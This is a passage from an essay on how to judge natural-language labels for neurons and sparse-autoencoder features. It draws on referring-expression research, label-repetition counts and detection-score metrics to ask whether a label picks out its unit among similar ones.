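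Even at this low weight, the second term helped. The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones on networks that they had left out of the training data, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning:

| Network and training images | Captioning alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | .27 | .35 |
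| ResNet, Places | .30 | .31 |

The gains range from tiny to substantial. But they don't show that readers could find the right neuron more often, because the annotators who wrote the human descriptions had no other neurons to compare. They saw one neuron's images at a time and took about 30 seconds to summarise the highlighted regions in a sentence. If an annotator wrote "animals" for a neuron that fires only on animals' legs, a system that also wrote "animals" would get a perfect score. Annotators also didn't agree closely with one another, with average BERTScores between .17 and .27 on these four networks.

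MILAN's descriptions were also shorter and less varied than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5 and using about 1,000 different words against 4,600. In one failure, the annotator wrote "sea life" and MILAN wrote "similar color patterns", which could describe many neurons.

Broad descriptions were good enough for some purposes. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with the correct label written in the corner, then tested it on pictures with a random and usually wrong label there. MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons contained "text", "word" or "letter". They deleted neurons from this group, starting with those the classifier needed least on ordinary images. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. The descriptions only had to identify the group, because the ranking by need selected the individual neurons.

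*CoSy* (2024) notes that a later labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, uses a softened version of MILAN's criterion. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues object to scoring descriptions against human summaries of a neuron's strongest images, because these images show only the extreme end of its behaviour. They instead use an image generator to draw what the explanation describes, then check whether the drawings activate the neuron more than a control set of natural images does. This tests the neuron itself, but the control images represent random concepts, so a broad explanation can still score well.

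Today's standard explainers do roughly what MILAN's captioning network did. They write far better English, but nothing in their procedure corresponds to p(d).

### Language models in reference games

Language models could supply what is missing, if they can reason about listeners. Besides their version of the Incremental Algorithm, Tsvilodub and colleagues built two models that interpret remarks, again splitting the work between language models and ordinary code. One dealt with odd phrasing, which listeners often take as a sign that something about the situation is odd too. The other checked which of Grice's maxims the speaker might have broken. This split lets researchers see which part failed when an answer is wrong.

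*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares how well language models choose words with how well they judge them, and reports asymmetries between the two abilities. A model used as both explainer and judge may therefore not be equally reliable in both roles.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rational speech act game with several turns. Each turn, the speaker reveals one property of the target, and the listener replies with the objects that remain possible. They win when only the target is left, and lose if the listener ever excludes it. If the target is unit A, "science" would leave A and C, and "animate" would then leave only A. After "science", the listener could reason that a speaker who meant C would probably have said "inanimate", and immediately exclude C. They would then win sooner, but by the earlier calculation, a listener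 who did this after every "science" would exclude the true target 7 times in 18.

Winning or losing such a game gives a speaker little information about which words helped. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* uses a model to estimate where a human listener would look while hearing a description, and rewards a speaker model according to these estimated eye movements. This speaker learned to produce much more pragmatically optimal descriptions than one rewarded only for the game's outcome. People don't look at a model's features this way, but one could record how a judge's choice among candidate units changes with each word.

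Most of this work assumes a cooperative listener who trusts the speaker. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) studies how people understand brief alerts from an AI system under time pressure. It points out that earlier speaker models that plan around a listener's growing knowledge had been tested only on simulated listeners, which fill in whatever the speaker omits and never suspect an oversight. People reading feature labels have good reason to suspect that an omission is an oversight.

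If readers can ask for more detail, the first label doesn't have to cover every need. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which applies the rational speech act model to database queries in ordinary English, draws on the observation that people in conversation avoid giving every detail at first and add more only when something is still unclear. A feature directory could likewise show "plural nouns" to someone browsing a layer, and add "in algebra" or "before 'are'" when a search returns several features with that label. Somebody would have to find these extra details beforehand by comparing the features.

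## How people refer, and how their success is measured

The speaker in the basic rational speech act model leaves out any word that takes effort to produce and doesn't help the listener find the target, but real speakers often include such words. In a typical experiment that Dale and Reiter describe, someone looks at a picture of a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and has to identify the bird. "The bird" would be enough, but people generally say "the white bird". A score that penalized every unnecessary word in an explanation would also penalize this normal way of speaking.

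### The white bird

The psychologist Pechmann tracked people's eye movements in experiments like this one and found that they start to speak before they have looked at everything. Dale and Reiter suggest that a speaker could say "the white bird" because they notice the black cup first and choose "white" to rule it out, then notice the white cup and add "bird". "Bird" alone would rule out both cups, but the speaker has already said "white". The Incremental Algorithm similarly keeps properties that later ones make unnecessary. A language model also writes one word at a time, but a program can have it revise an explanation before anyone reads it.

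Dale and Reiter offer two other explanations. Speakers may mention colour because it helps the listener spot the bird, or they may be repeating a combination of colour and noun that worked before. *Generation of Referring Expressions* (van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues, 2011) reports that in later studies by Pechmann and a colleague, speakers always mentioned colour, even when it ruled nothing out, but did not always mention size. Size takes more effort, because the speaker has to compare the object with others.

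*Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) measured how often people add unnecessary details and whether listeners mind. Ten students looked at pictures of an object changing place and told another person how to move the real object. When there were two apples and only one was on a towel, the students specified which apple they meant 98% of the time. When there was only one apple, they still added a phrase such as "on the towel" 30% of the time.

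A second group of 22 people rated instructions from 1 to 5, and too little information lowered their ratings more than too much. With two apples in view, instructions that didn't specify which one scored 2.8 on average, compared with 4.35 for those that did. With one apple, "put the apple in the box" scored 4.91, and the longer "put the apple on the towel in the box" scored 4.3. In a follow-up with better-matched instructions, the gap in the one-apple case was smaller and not statistically significant.

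The third experiment found that the extra words hindered listeners, an effect that had mostly not shown up in the ratings. People moved real objects while a camera recorded where they looked. When they heard "put the apple on the towel in the box", they glanced at a second, empty towel and looked at the box about 300 milliseconds later than they did after the shorter instruction. They still put the apple in the right place almost every time.

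This delay probably comes more from grammar than from redundancy. At first, "on the towel" sounds like the place where the apple should go. Engelhardt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people looked at the empty towel on 55% of trials after this wording, but almost never after the equally redundant "the apple that's on the towel".

Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, dispute earlier findings that people don't mind unnecessary information. They found that speakers and listeners are sensitive to both too much and too little information, and they attribute the earlier findings to pragmatic factors. Davies and Katsos (2010) point out that speakers seldom over-describe when there are only a few objects with clear differences. So there is no single natural rate of redundancy for an explainer to copy.

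### When an extra word helps

A property can be unnecessary by Dale and Reiter's definition and still be useful. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that words fit objects to varying degrees. People may disagree about whether a pin is small, because that depends on what they compare it with, but they are less likely to disagree about whether it is blue.

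Their version of the rational speech act model therefore replaces "true" and "false" with numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose "small" has a value of 0.8 for a small pin and 0.2 for a big one, while "blue" has 0.99 for a blue pin and 0.01 for a red one. The value of a phrase is the product of the values of its words. The target is a small blue pin, and the distractors are a big blue pin and a big red pin. "Small" should be enough to identify the target, but the literal listener gives it a probability of only

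0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

For "small blue", the probability is

0.792 / (0.792 + 0.198 + 0.002) ≈ 0.80

"Blue" helps because it almost eliminates the big red pin, which a listener with a different idea of "small" might otherwise have considered. The reverse hardly works. If the target is the big red pin, "red" alone already gives it 0.98, and "big red" gives it 0.99. (The paper's table has a smaller gain for the small blue pin, from 0.48 to 0.50, because the calculation behind it exponentiates the values first. In that version, adding "big" to "red" makes the description slightly worse.)

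Degen and colleagues tested the model on 58 pairs of people online. The speaker typed messages and the listener clicked on an object. The two saw the objects in different orders, so descriptions like "the one on the left" didn't help. In half of the 72 rounds, either size alone or colour alone was enough to identify the target among two to four distractors. Speakers added an unnecessary colour far more often than an unnecessary size, and they added colour more often when more of the distractors differed from the target in colour. An earlier study that Degen and colleagues cite found an unnecessary colour in 79% of descriptions and an unnecessary size in 7%.

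The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average behaviour in each condition, although the researchers had fitted its five parameters to the same data. This is evidence about speakers and doesn't prove that listeners benefit. Engelhardt and colleagues mention a 1982 study by Deutsch and Pechmann that suggests they do. Speakers in that study over-described on more than a quarter of trials, and the longer descriptions led to more efficient searches.

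By the same calculation, adding "plural" to "animate nouns in scientific text" helps identify unit A, the invented unit that fires on plural animate nouns in scientific text. The addition gained nothing when meanings were strictly true or false. But "scientific text" is vague in the way "small" is, since a judge may be unsure whether it covers a magazine article on beetles. If "scientific text" has a value of 0.8 where it applies and 0.2 where it doesn't, and "plural" and "animate" have values of 0.99 and 0.01, the shorter description gives A a probability of 0.66 among the four units. Adding "plural" raises this to 0.79, mostly because it eliminates B, the unit for singular animate nouns in fiction.

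People also tend to mention properties that are unusual for the kind of thing they are describing. When only one banana is in view, speakers almost always call it "the blue banana" if it is blue, but never "the yellow banana" if it is yellow. Degen and colleagues attribute this to the word "banana" being a poor fit for a blue banana. Similarly, "negative contractions" is a poor fit for a feature that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". The explanation should mention this restriction even if no other feature in the layer responds to contractions.

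### Scoring descriptions by how human they sound

If people's descriptions aren't the shortest possible, one option is to judge an algorithm by how closely it imitates them. Van Deemter's group built the TUNA corpus for this purpose. In a controlled experiment, people described pieces of furniture or photographs of faces, and each description had to identify its target without help from earlier conversation. The corpus pairs the attributes each person mentioned with those of the target and distractors, so an algorithm can attempt the same task. In 2007, 13 teams entered 22 algorithms in a public competition based on the corpus.

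One of the competition's main measures was the Dice coefficient. If a person mentioned the set of attributes H and the algorithm chose the set M, the score is

2 × |H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|)

where |H| is the number of attributes in H, and H ∩ M contains the attributes that both sets share. Suppose someone describes unit A as "plural animate nouns in scientific text", and an algorithm chooses only "animate" and "scientific text". The score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8. An algorithm that chooses "plural" and "animate" also scores 0.8, although its description fits unit D too. The measure rewards overlap with the human description whether or not the shared words identify anything.

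By this kind of standard, the Incremental Algorithm can do very well or badly. *Evaluating algorithms for the Generation of Referring Expressions using a balanced corpus* (Gatt, van der Sluis and van Deemter) found that it matched human descriptions best, but that its performance was hard to predict because it depended on manual settings. *Evaluating Algorithms for the Generation of Referring Expressions* (van der Sluis, Gatt and van Deemter) reports that the choice of preference order became hugely important in more complex domains.

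In a final analysis of both furniture and faces, van Deemter and colleagues found that the algorithm did worse than its main competitors with some attribute orders. Neither psychological findings nor the frequency of attributes in a corpus reliably predicted which order would work.

Krahmer and colleagues answered that a few human descriptions are enough to find a good order. Van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Assessing the Incremental Algorithm*, that this doesn't show whether the algorithm then beats its competitors. They had already recommended looking for alternatives inspired by the Greedy Heuristic, which need no fixed order. This advice seems sensible for units too, since nobody has such an order for them.

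### Timing readers and counting their mistakes

All of this assumes that a description more like a person's is a better one. Belz and Gatt (2008) checked this assumption in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* by giving readers descriptions from 15 of the competition's systems. In each of two experiments, 30 people read descriptions and clicked on the pictures they thought the descriptions referred to, for a total of 2,250 trials. In the first experiment, the description and the pictures appeared together. In the second, people read the description before asking to see the pictures, so the researchers could time reading and searching separately.

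None of the likeness measures predicted better performance. In the second experiment, the Dice coefficient had no statistically significant correlation with reading time (0.12), the time taken to find the picture (−0.28), or the error rate (−0.39). The only significant result for any likeness measure was that more human-like wording went with slower reading. Readers were slowest to find the picture with the system that had the highest Dice score, taking about 2.2 seconds, compared with less than 1.8 for the fastest system.

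With only 15 systems, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate link between likeness and fewer errors. It does show that likeness is a poor substitute for testing readers. MILAN's BERTScores, which compare its neuron labels with human ones, also measure likeness.

All the systems in the study produced distinguishing descriptions, which fitted the target and no distractor according to the database. People still chose the wrong picture 7% to 15% of the time in the first experiment and 1% to 7% of the time in the second, depending on the system. So meeting conditions C1 and C2 does not guarantee that a reader will identify the target.

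Readers tended to search more slowly with systems that produced minimal descriptions more often (a correlation of 0.56). This is weak evidence that redundancy helps, because the correlation depends heavily on one system that always produced minimal descriptions and had slow readers. Without that system, the correlation in the published figures falls to about 0.2.

Ratings can miss differences in how well descriptions work. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, discuss a study in which human judges rated advanced neural models no differently from a simple rule-based system. They suspect the problem was that the study relied only on ratings. Similarly, in the apple experiments, ratings barely differed even though people's eye movements clearly did. An explanation of a model's internals can also read well but lead its reader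 to pick the wrong unit, so evaluators should have readers choose the unit they think it describes.

### Reference as joint work

The readers in these experiments couldn't ask for a better description, as a listener in conversation can. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) studied such conversations in eight pairs of students. The two students in each pair sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made from a few geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They did this six times, with a new order each time.

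In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 speaking turns per figure. By the sixth, they needed eight words and about one turn. One director first compared a figure to a person ice skating with two arms sticking out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". Only 2% of the cards ended up in the wrong place.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by treating reference as something two people do together. The speaker offers a phrase, and the listener accepts it by saying "okay" or letting the conversation continue. If the phrase isn't good enough, the listener can ask "Which one?", and they repair, extend or replace it until both are satisfied. The share of placements completed with a single phrase and a simple acceptance rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

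Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast this with the literary model, in which people refer to things as if writing to distant readers. Although that model describes conversation badly, it describes feature labels well, because someone who reads "plural nouns" in a directory can't ask "Which ones?", and the explainer gets no feedback when a reader picks the wrong feature. They suggest that writers have a weaker duty, to try to write so that readers should be able to understand them well enough for the purpose at hand. An explainer given only one feature can't do this for a reader choosing among several.

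Feedback also makes short phrases possible. Earlier experiments found that people shorten repeated references less when they talk into a tape recorder. A phrase like "the ice skater" works because two people have already agreed on what it means. A newcomer looking at all 12 figures might not know which one it refers to. A research team's nickname for a feature can have the same problem, so a directory that adopts it should include the longer description it came from.

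The first round, when the partners had no shared history, is the best guide to writing a label that has to make sense on its own. Directors usually started with what the whole figure resembled and then, for 42% of the figures, added some literal detail about its shape. For example, one director described a burning candle and then mentioned the diamond at the top. An explanation could likewise start with a general idea and then add a few details that the reader can check, as in "plural nouns, mostly in algebra, often before 'are'".

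### Language models as speakers

Language models that write explanations have little of this practice in working with a listener. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) cites research showing that, unlike people, models don't spontaneously make their own language more efficient over several turns. It also tests vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on human conversations in which the speakers return to the same objects repeatedly, and finds that the models do badly. It cites another study in which people consistently did better than such models at working out which dot in a three-dimensional scene a speaker meant. So a model acting as judge may pick the wrong unit even when the explanation is good, and it is worth having people check a sample.

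Models can learn to refer better. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* tested a speaker model on human listeners before and after training it on estimated eye movements. Before this training, its descriptions averaged 15.4 words, and listeners found the right object 75.2% of the time. Afterwards, they averaged 4.0 words, and listeners succeeded 80.0% of the time. Removing more than eleven words did no harm overall, so most of them can't have helped listeners the way "blue" does in "the small blue pin".

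An evaluator could distinguish these two kinds of redundancy, which a word count can't, by removing words from an explanation and testing whether readers become worse at choosing the unit or at predicting when it fires. Removing "plural" from the explanation of unit A would make readers worse at one of these tasks, whereas removing "references to" from the label "references to 'state'" probably wouldn't.

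## How many units share one explanation

Testing whether readers pick the right unit takes time, but counting how often each label appears requires only a list of labels. The counts depend on who wrote the labels, how long they are, and which units they describe.

### Longer labels for the same neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 neurons in a late layer of a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and airports. Their program compared the parts of photographs that activated each neuron with the parts people had marked as showing each of 1,105 concepts, and labelled the neuron with the concept that overlapped most. It measured overlap with the same score that gave "dog" 2/3 for the pets neuron, applied to areas of pictures instead of whole pictures. The program could also join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", adding one at a time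 and keeping the ten best formulas at each step.

The researchers repeated this for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, mostly using words and parts of speech as the concepts. They then counted how many of the distinct labels occurred only once:

| Maximum concepts per label | Image network | Sentence network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |
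| 10 | 100% | 100% |

These percentages make sharing look rarer than it was, because they are percentages of labels, not neurons. With one concept per label, each label in the image network applied to 2.61 neurons on average, so the 512 neurons had about 196 distinct labels. The 42% of labels that occurred once belonged to about 82 neurons. The other 430 or so neurons (84%) each shared a label with at least one other neuron. Fifteen neurons were labeled "pool table", and twelve were labeled "house".

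Formulas with up to three concepts nearly eliminated the repeats. Some longer formulas are clearly more informative, though others may just be longer. The single-concept label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. Its ten-part formula also covers baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, and excludes football fields, which raises the overlap to 0.17. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

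Other formulas gain little from the extra terms. For neuron 0, "reception or work surface or bar" has an overlap of 0.106. Seven more terms, including "not desk", "not bottle" and "not drawer", raise it to 0.107. Across the layer, the average overlap rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For 27 neurons that Mu and Andreas list in numerical order, without picking the best examples, the average is 0.060 with one concept, 0.089 with up to three and 0.103 with up to ten, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from the first two added concepts.

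Uniqueness is weak evidence. Joining three of the 1,105 concepts with "or" gives more than 220 million formulas, so 512 neurons would hardly ever share one even if the program chose formulas at random. Three neurons have the label "sink or toilet or bathtub", and two others have "sink or toilet or countertop". These count as different labels, although someone looking at a photograph of a bathroom couldn't use them to predict which neurons would fire. A better test would be whether each formula fits its own neuron better than it fits the most similar neurons.

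### 722 features and 235 labels

McCann studied labels that people wrote by hand for SAE features in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). McCann found only 235 different labels on 722 features, and 593 of the features (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other. This is close to the 84% for image neurons with single-concept labels.

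The labels are short, averaging three words, and a few of them do much of the work. The ten most common cover 38.9% of the features, and "plural nouns" alone covers 101. (McCann's numbers don't quite add up. The collection has 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, and removing the one duplicate he mentions would leave 746, not 722. The difference is too small to change the overall picture.)

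McCann also reports that the average label applies to 3.07 features, which is 722 divided by 235. This understates how much sharing a reader would meet. Suppose a school has one class of 28 pupils and one of two. The average class has 15 pupils, but almost every pupil is in the class of 28. Similarly, features with common labels make up most of the collection. To find the average group size for a randomly chosen feature, each group has to count once for every feature in it:

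(101² + 36² + 25² + … ) / 722

Someone who picks a feature at random and searches for its label should expect to find about 22 features on average, including the one they started with. The fifteen largest groups alone contribute 20.2 to this average.

### Descriptive resolution

McCann's main measure expresses the same problem in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one unit out of four takes two bits, and picking one out of N equally likely units takes log₂N. The descriptive resolution of a set of labels is the number of bits that a label supplies on average:

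I(F; A) = log₂N − Σ (n/N) · log₂n

F is a feature chosen at random, and A is its annotation, or label. The sum runs over the different labels, and n is the number of features with a given label. The sum measures the uncertainty about F that remains after someone reads the label.

In the example of the four invented noun units, suppose the two units for plural animate nouns, one for scientific text and one for fiction, share the label "plural animate nouns", while the other two each have their own label. Choosing one of the four takes two bits. Half the time, the label leaves two candidates, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the rest of the time it leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the labels supply 1.5 of the two bits.

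In McCann's collection, identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65, or 70%, and leave 2.85. Since 2^2.85 is about 7.2, this is like having to choose among seven equally likely candidates. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for almost a third of the remaining uncertainty:

(101/722) · log₂101 ≈ 0.93 bits

Seven and 22 candidates are both correct averages of the same group sizes. Seven comes from averaging logarithms, which reduces the influence of very large groups. It suits someone who can keep halving the list with good questions, while 22 suits someone who has to open each feature in turn and look at its examples.

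### Two models and many layers

The collection mixes two models and many layers. Separating the models hardly reduces the ambiguity, though it seems fairer because a reader usually knows whether a feature belongs to Gemma or Pythia. McCann reports that the labels supply 61.8% of the necessary bits for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia, which leaves the equivalent of about ten candidates in Gemma and three in Pythia. Averaged over the collection, knowing the model removes less than 0.2 of the 2.85 bits.

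Knowing the site (the layer and component) rules out more candidates, but still leaves more than five on average for "plural nouns". The fifteen largest groups contain 326 features and 102 combinations of label and site, or about three features per combination, so a label would often be ambiguous even with its site specified.

### Features from grammar circuits

The choice of features is a more serious problem. Marks and colleagues wanted to trace circuits, so they labelled features that mattered for particular tasks rather than a representative sample.

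Most of the Pythia circuits that the researchers labelled in full concern subject–verb agreement. They gave the model pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured how strongly it preferred "is" or "are" as the next word. For each feature, they estimated how much this preference would change if the feature took the value it had on the other input, and they kept the features whose effects exceeded a threshold. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", they set the threshold high enough to leave 86 nodes, to keep labelling by hand manageable.

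Another circuit came from a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The circuit had 67 features, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names. Two other circuits were for continuing numbered sequences and predicting the word "to".

Features that help a model choose between "is" and "are" will often respond to plural nouns, so a sample of them would overestimate how often features in general share labels. McCann similarly suggests that Gemma's labels repeat more mainly because the collection has more Gemma features in one conceptual area. The fifteen largest groups all concern grammatical number or gendered words, and together they make up 45% of the collection.

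Without those fifteen groups, 396 features remain, and 267 of them (67%) still share a label, but in much smaller groups that average about three features each. So the enormous groups probably reflect the choice of tasks, while smaller-scale sharing seems common in the rest of the collection too. The remaining features aren't a random sample either, so the 67% doesn't measure how often features share labels in a whole SAE.

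The biased sample is still the relevant one for anyone reading a circuit, because the features in a grammar circuit are the ones its reader has to tell apart. The collection also leaves out features that would have been labeled "plural nouns" but had too little effect on the task to appear in a circuit.

### What the annotators wrote

The annotators may also have known more than they put in the labels. Marks and colleagues summarised one circuit by grouping features by function, such as detecting the subject's number or promoting a particular verb form. Consistent labels help with this, because a different phrase for every feature would make the groups harder to see. The annotators added optional notes to 70 features. McCann found words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except" in 39 of these notes, which suggests that the annotators knew the short labels were incomplete.

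Annotators also differ in what they notice. In a separate exercise, Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were. The researchers often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar. The people who labelled the circuits seem to have named grammar and overlooked topic. If a feature fires on plural nouns in political writing, either kind of label could be accurate, but many other features could share it. Fewer would share a label that mentioned both properties.

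Counting exact matches also misses labels that mean almost the same thing. "Promotes plural verbs" appears on 18 features, "predicts plural verbs" on 14, and "promotes plural verb forms" on nine, and McCann counts these as three different labels. Labels can also include one another. The collection has 36 features for "plural animate nouns" and 19 for "plural inanimate nouns", and "plural nouns" is true of all of these as well. A feature labeled "plural nouns" therefore shares that description with at least 155 others, only 100 of which have the identical label.

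A shared label is harmless, though, if the features behave alike. McCann counted labels but didn't compare when the features fire, so his figures don't show how much of the repetition is harmless and how much would mislead someone.

### Five coffee features

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) did compare labels with behaviour, in a larger model. It used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and an SAE with about 32,000 features for each layer. A language model had written the labels. One appendix lists all 157 features whose labels contain the word "coffee".

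Exact repetition is much rarer here than in the hand-labelled collection. Fifteen labels occur more than once and together cover 38 of the 157 features (24%). Identifying one feature takes 7.29 bits, of which the labels supply 6.96 (95%). McCann expected machine-written labels to repeat at least as often as human ones, because automatic explainers use a narrower range of descriptions. The coffee labels seem to contradict this, although one topic in one model is a small test, and the features aren't comparable with those from the grammar circuits.

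Much of the difference comes from wording. At least 16 of the labels mean little more than "coffee". In layer 25, for example, one feature is labeled "mentions of coffee-related terms" and another "references to coffee or related terms". No two features in the same layer have exactly the same label, so adding the layer number to each label would make all 157 unique. By McCann's measure, the labels would then identify every feature perfectly.

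The researchers' experiment on layer 18 shows why that result would be misleading. Five features in this layer have different labels that all mention coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label especially well. "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" were for the feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", while "Latte art" and "Coffeehouse playlist" were for the one about cafés. They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. They rescaled the results so that features with generally high activations wouldn't dominate:

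| Feature, by shortened label | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee in general | Terms for experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
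| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels distinguished the features, the highest number in each column would be on the diagonal, which pairs each feature with its own terms. This happens in only two of the five columns, and chance would produce one on average. Phrases for the cultural-significance feature, such as "Espresso diplomacy" and "Caffeine capitalism", got the strongest response from the general coffee feature. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions can't distinguish these features, and suggest that the features may have come from splitting a single coffee cluster.

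This is a rough test because it uses only ten phrases per feature, and isolated phrases are a poor way to test at least one of the features. The "drinks" feature fires mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It fires in "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone, so it was unlikely to fire on "Pinot Noir". This also shows that the five features aren't interchangeable. A label such as "what someone drinks, after 'cup of' or 'drank'" would probably have distinguished this feature from the other four, but the explainer's label left out the preceding words and mentioned wine and coffee instead.

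Features with identical labels can differ just as much. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, are all labeled "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", which it normally continued with "a margarita", and strengthened each feature by the same factor. At a setting of five, the layer 6 feature made the model repeat the word "coffee" and write little else. The layer 19 feature made it write fluently about drinking coffee black. With the layer 29 feature, it still wrote "a margarita".

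The layer 29 feature fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Someone who chose this feature by its label to control what the model writes about coffee would also have changed what it writes about burials.

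## Scores that test whether an explanation picks out its unit

A detection test may not reveal any of the confusion among the coffee features, because its non-activating texts, or negatives, are usually random, and random texts are rarely about coffee.

Suppose a layer has five units that fire on different kinds of text about coffee, such as café reviews, brewing advice and commodity prices. An explainer labels the café unit "coffee". A judge who takes this literally says yes to every text that mentions coffee and no to every other text. All the texts that activate the café unit mention coffee, so the judge gets 100% of them right. If 1 in 200 of the random negatives mentions coffee, the judge gets 99.5% of those right too. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures, is

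(100% + 99.5%) / 2 = 99.75%

Now replace the random negatives with texts that activate one of the other four units but not the café unit. The judge says yes to all of these as well, and is wrong every time:

(100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

A judge could do as well by tossing a coin.

With 100 random negatives, there is a 61% chance that none mentions coffee, which would give the label "coffee" a perfect score. Even an ideal label can beat "coffee" by only a quarter of a percentage point on average, and one wrong answer in a test of 200 texts lowers the score by twice that. A more precise label can therefore score worse. If the judge misses one activating text in 100 when using "café reviews that mention coffee", and makes no other mistakes, that label's balanced accuracy is 99.5%. An explainer that kept the highest-scoring label would keep "coffee". McCann predicts this effect, arguing that selection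 by detection scores favours labels that are true of a whole group of units.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

The formula that turns a judge's answers into a score can also keep the score from detecting that a label is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such metrics on neurons from vision and language models, using data that shows which inputs each concept applies to. To imitate a label that is too broad, they marked extra inputs at random as showing the concept until the number of marked inputs doubled. To imitate one that is too narrow, they removed half the marks. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests, both on the real neurons and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

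The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the label covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the neuron. F1 combines the two. AUC is the chance that an activating input gets a higher rating than a non-activating one. Overlap is the measure on which "dog" scored 2/3 for the pets neuron.

| Metric | Label made too broad | Label made too narrow |
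|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 99% |
| Precision | 99.8% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 24% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 99% |
| AUC | 59% | 95% |
| Correlation, half the inputs strongly activating | 60% | 88% |
| Correlation, inputs drawn evenly | 99.9% | 99% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 94% |
| Overlap | 99.8% | 94% |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, F1, overlap, cosine similarity and a measure of the trade-off between precision and recall. Correlation passed only when the researchers drew inputs evenly from the whole dataset. It fails in OpenAI's original simulation method, which takes half its inputs from the strongest activations. Replacing the random extra marks with a real broader category gave essentially the same results.

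Most of the failures happen because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on a share q of inputs, and its label is perfect. Doubling the marked inputs adds mistakes on q/(1 − q) of the non-activating ones, so balanced accuracy falls by

q / (2(1 − q))

For a unit that fires on one text in 1,000, this is about 0.0005, too small to count as a drop in the test. Overlap falls from 1 to 1/2 and F1 from 1 to 2/3, no matter how rarely the unit fires.

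A better metric would therefore give the label "coffee" a low score without referring to other units. If the café unit fires on one text in 1,000, and about five others in every 1,000 mention coffee, the label's overlap with the unit is only 1/6. To measure this directly, the judge has to read about 100,000 texts to find 100 that activate the unit. A researcher could sample more of the activating texts and correct for this, but small errors by the judge would then greatly distort the result. If the judge wrongly matches one unrelated text in 100 to the label, that adds about ten mistakes per 1,000 texts. The overlap drops to about 1/16 for "coffee", and even a perfect label gets only 1/11.

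A label's low overlap with its own unit also doesn't show whether the label fits another unit better. If the brewing unit fires on two of the six coffee texts per 1,000, "coffee" has an overlap of 1/3 with it, twice its overlap with the café unit. Someone using overlap to find the unit the label was written for would then choose the brewing unit instead of the café unit.

One can instead keep the balanced test and use harder negatives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose non-activating sentences that are similar to activating ones, which makes it easier to show that an explanation is wrong. They report that explanations tend to be too broad, and that their negatives expose biases in existing methods. For the café unit, such negatives would include other texts about coffee, which the explanation "coffee" would often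 misclassify. Replacing only ten of the 100 random negatives with these texts would lower the explanation's balanced accuracy to about 95%.

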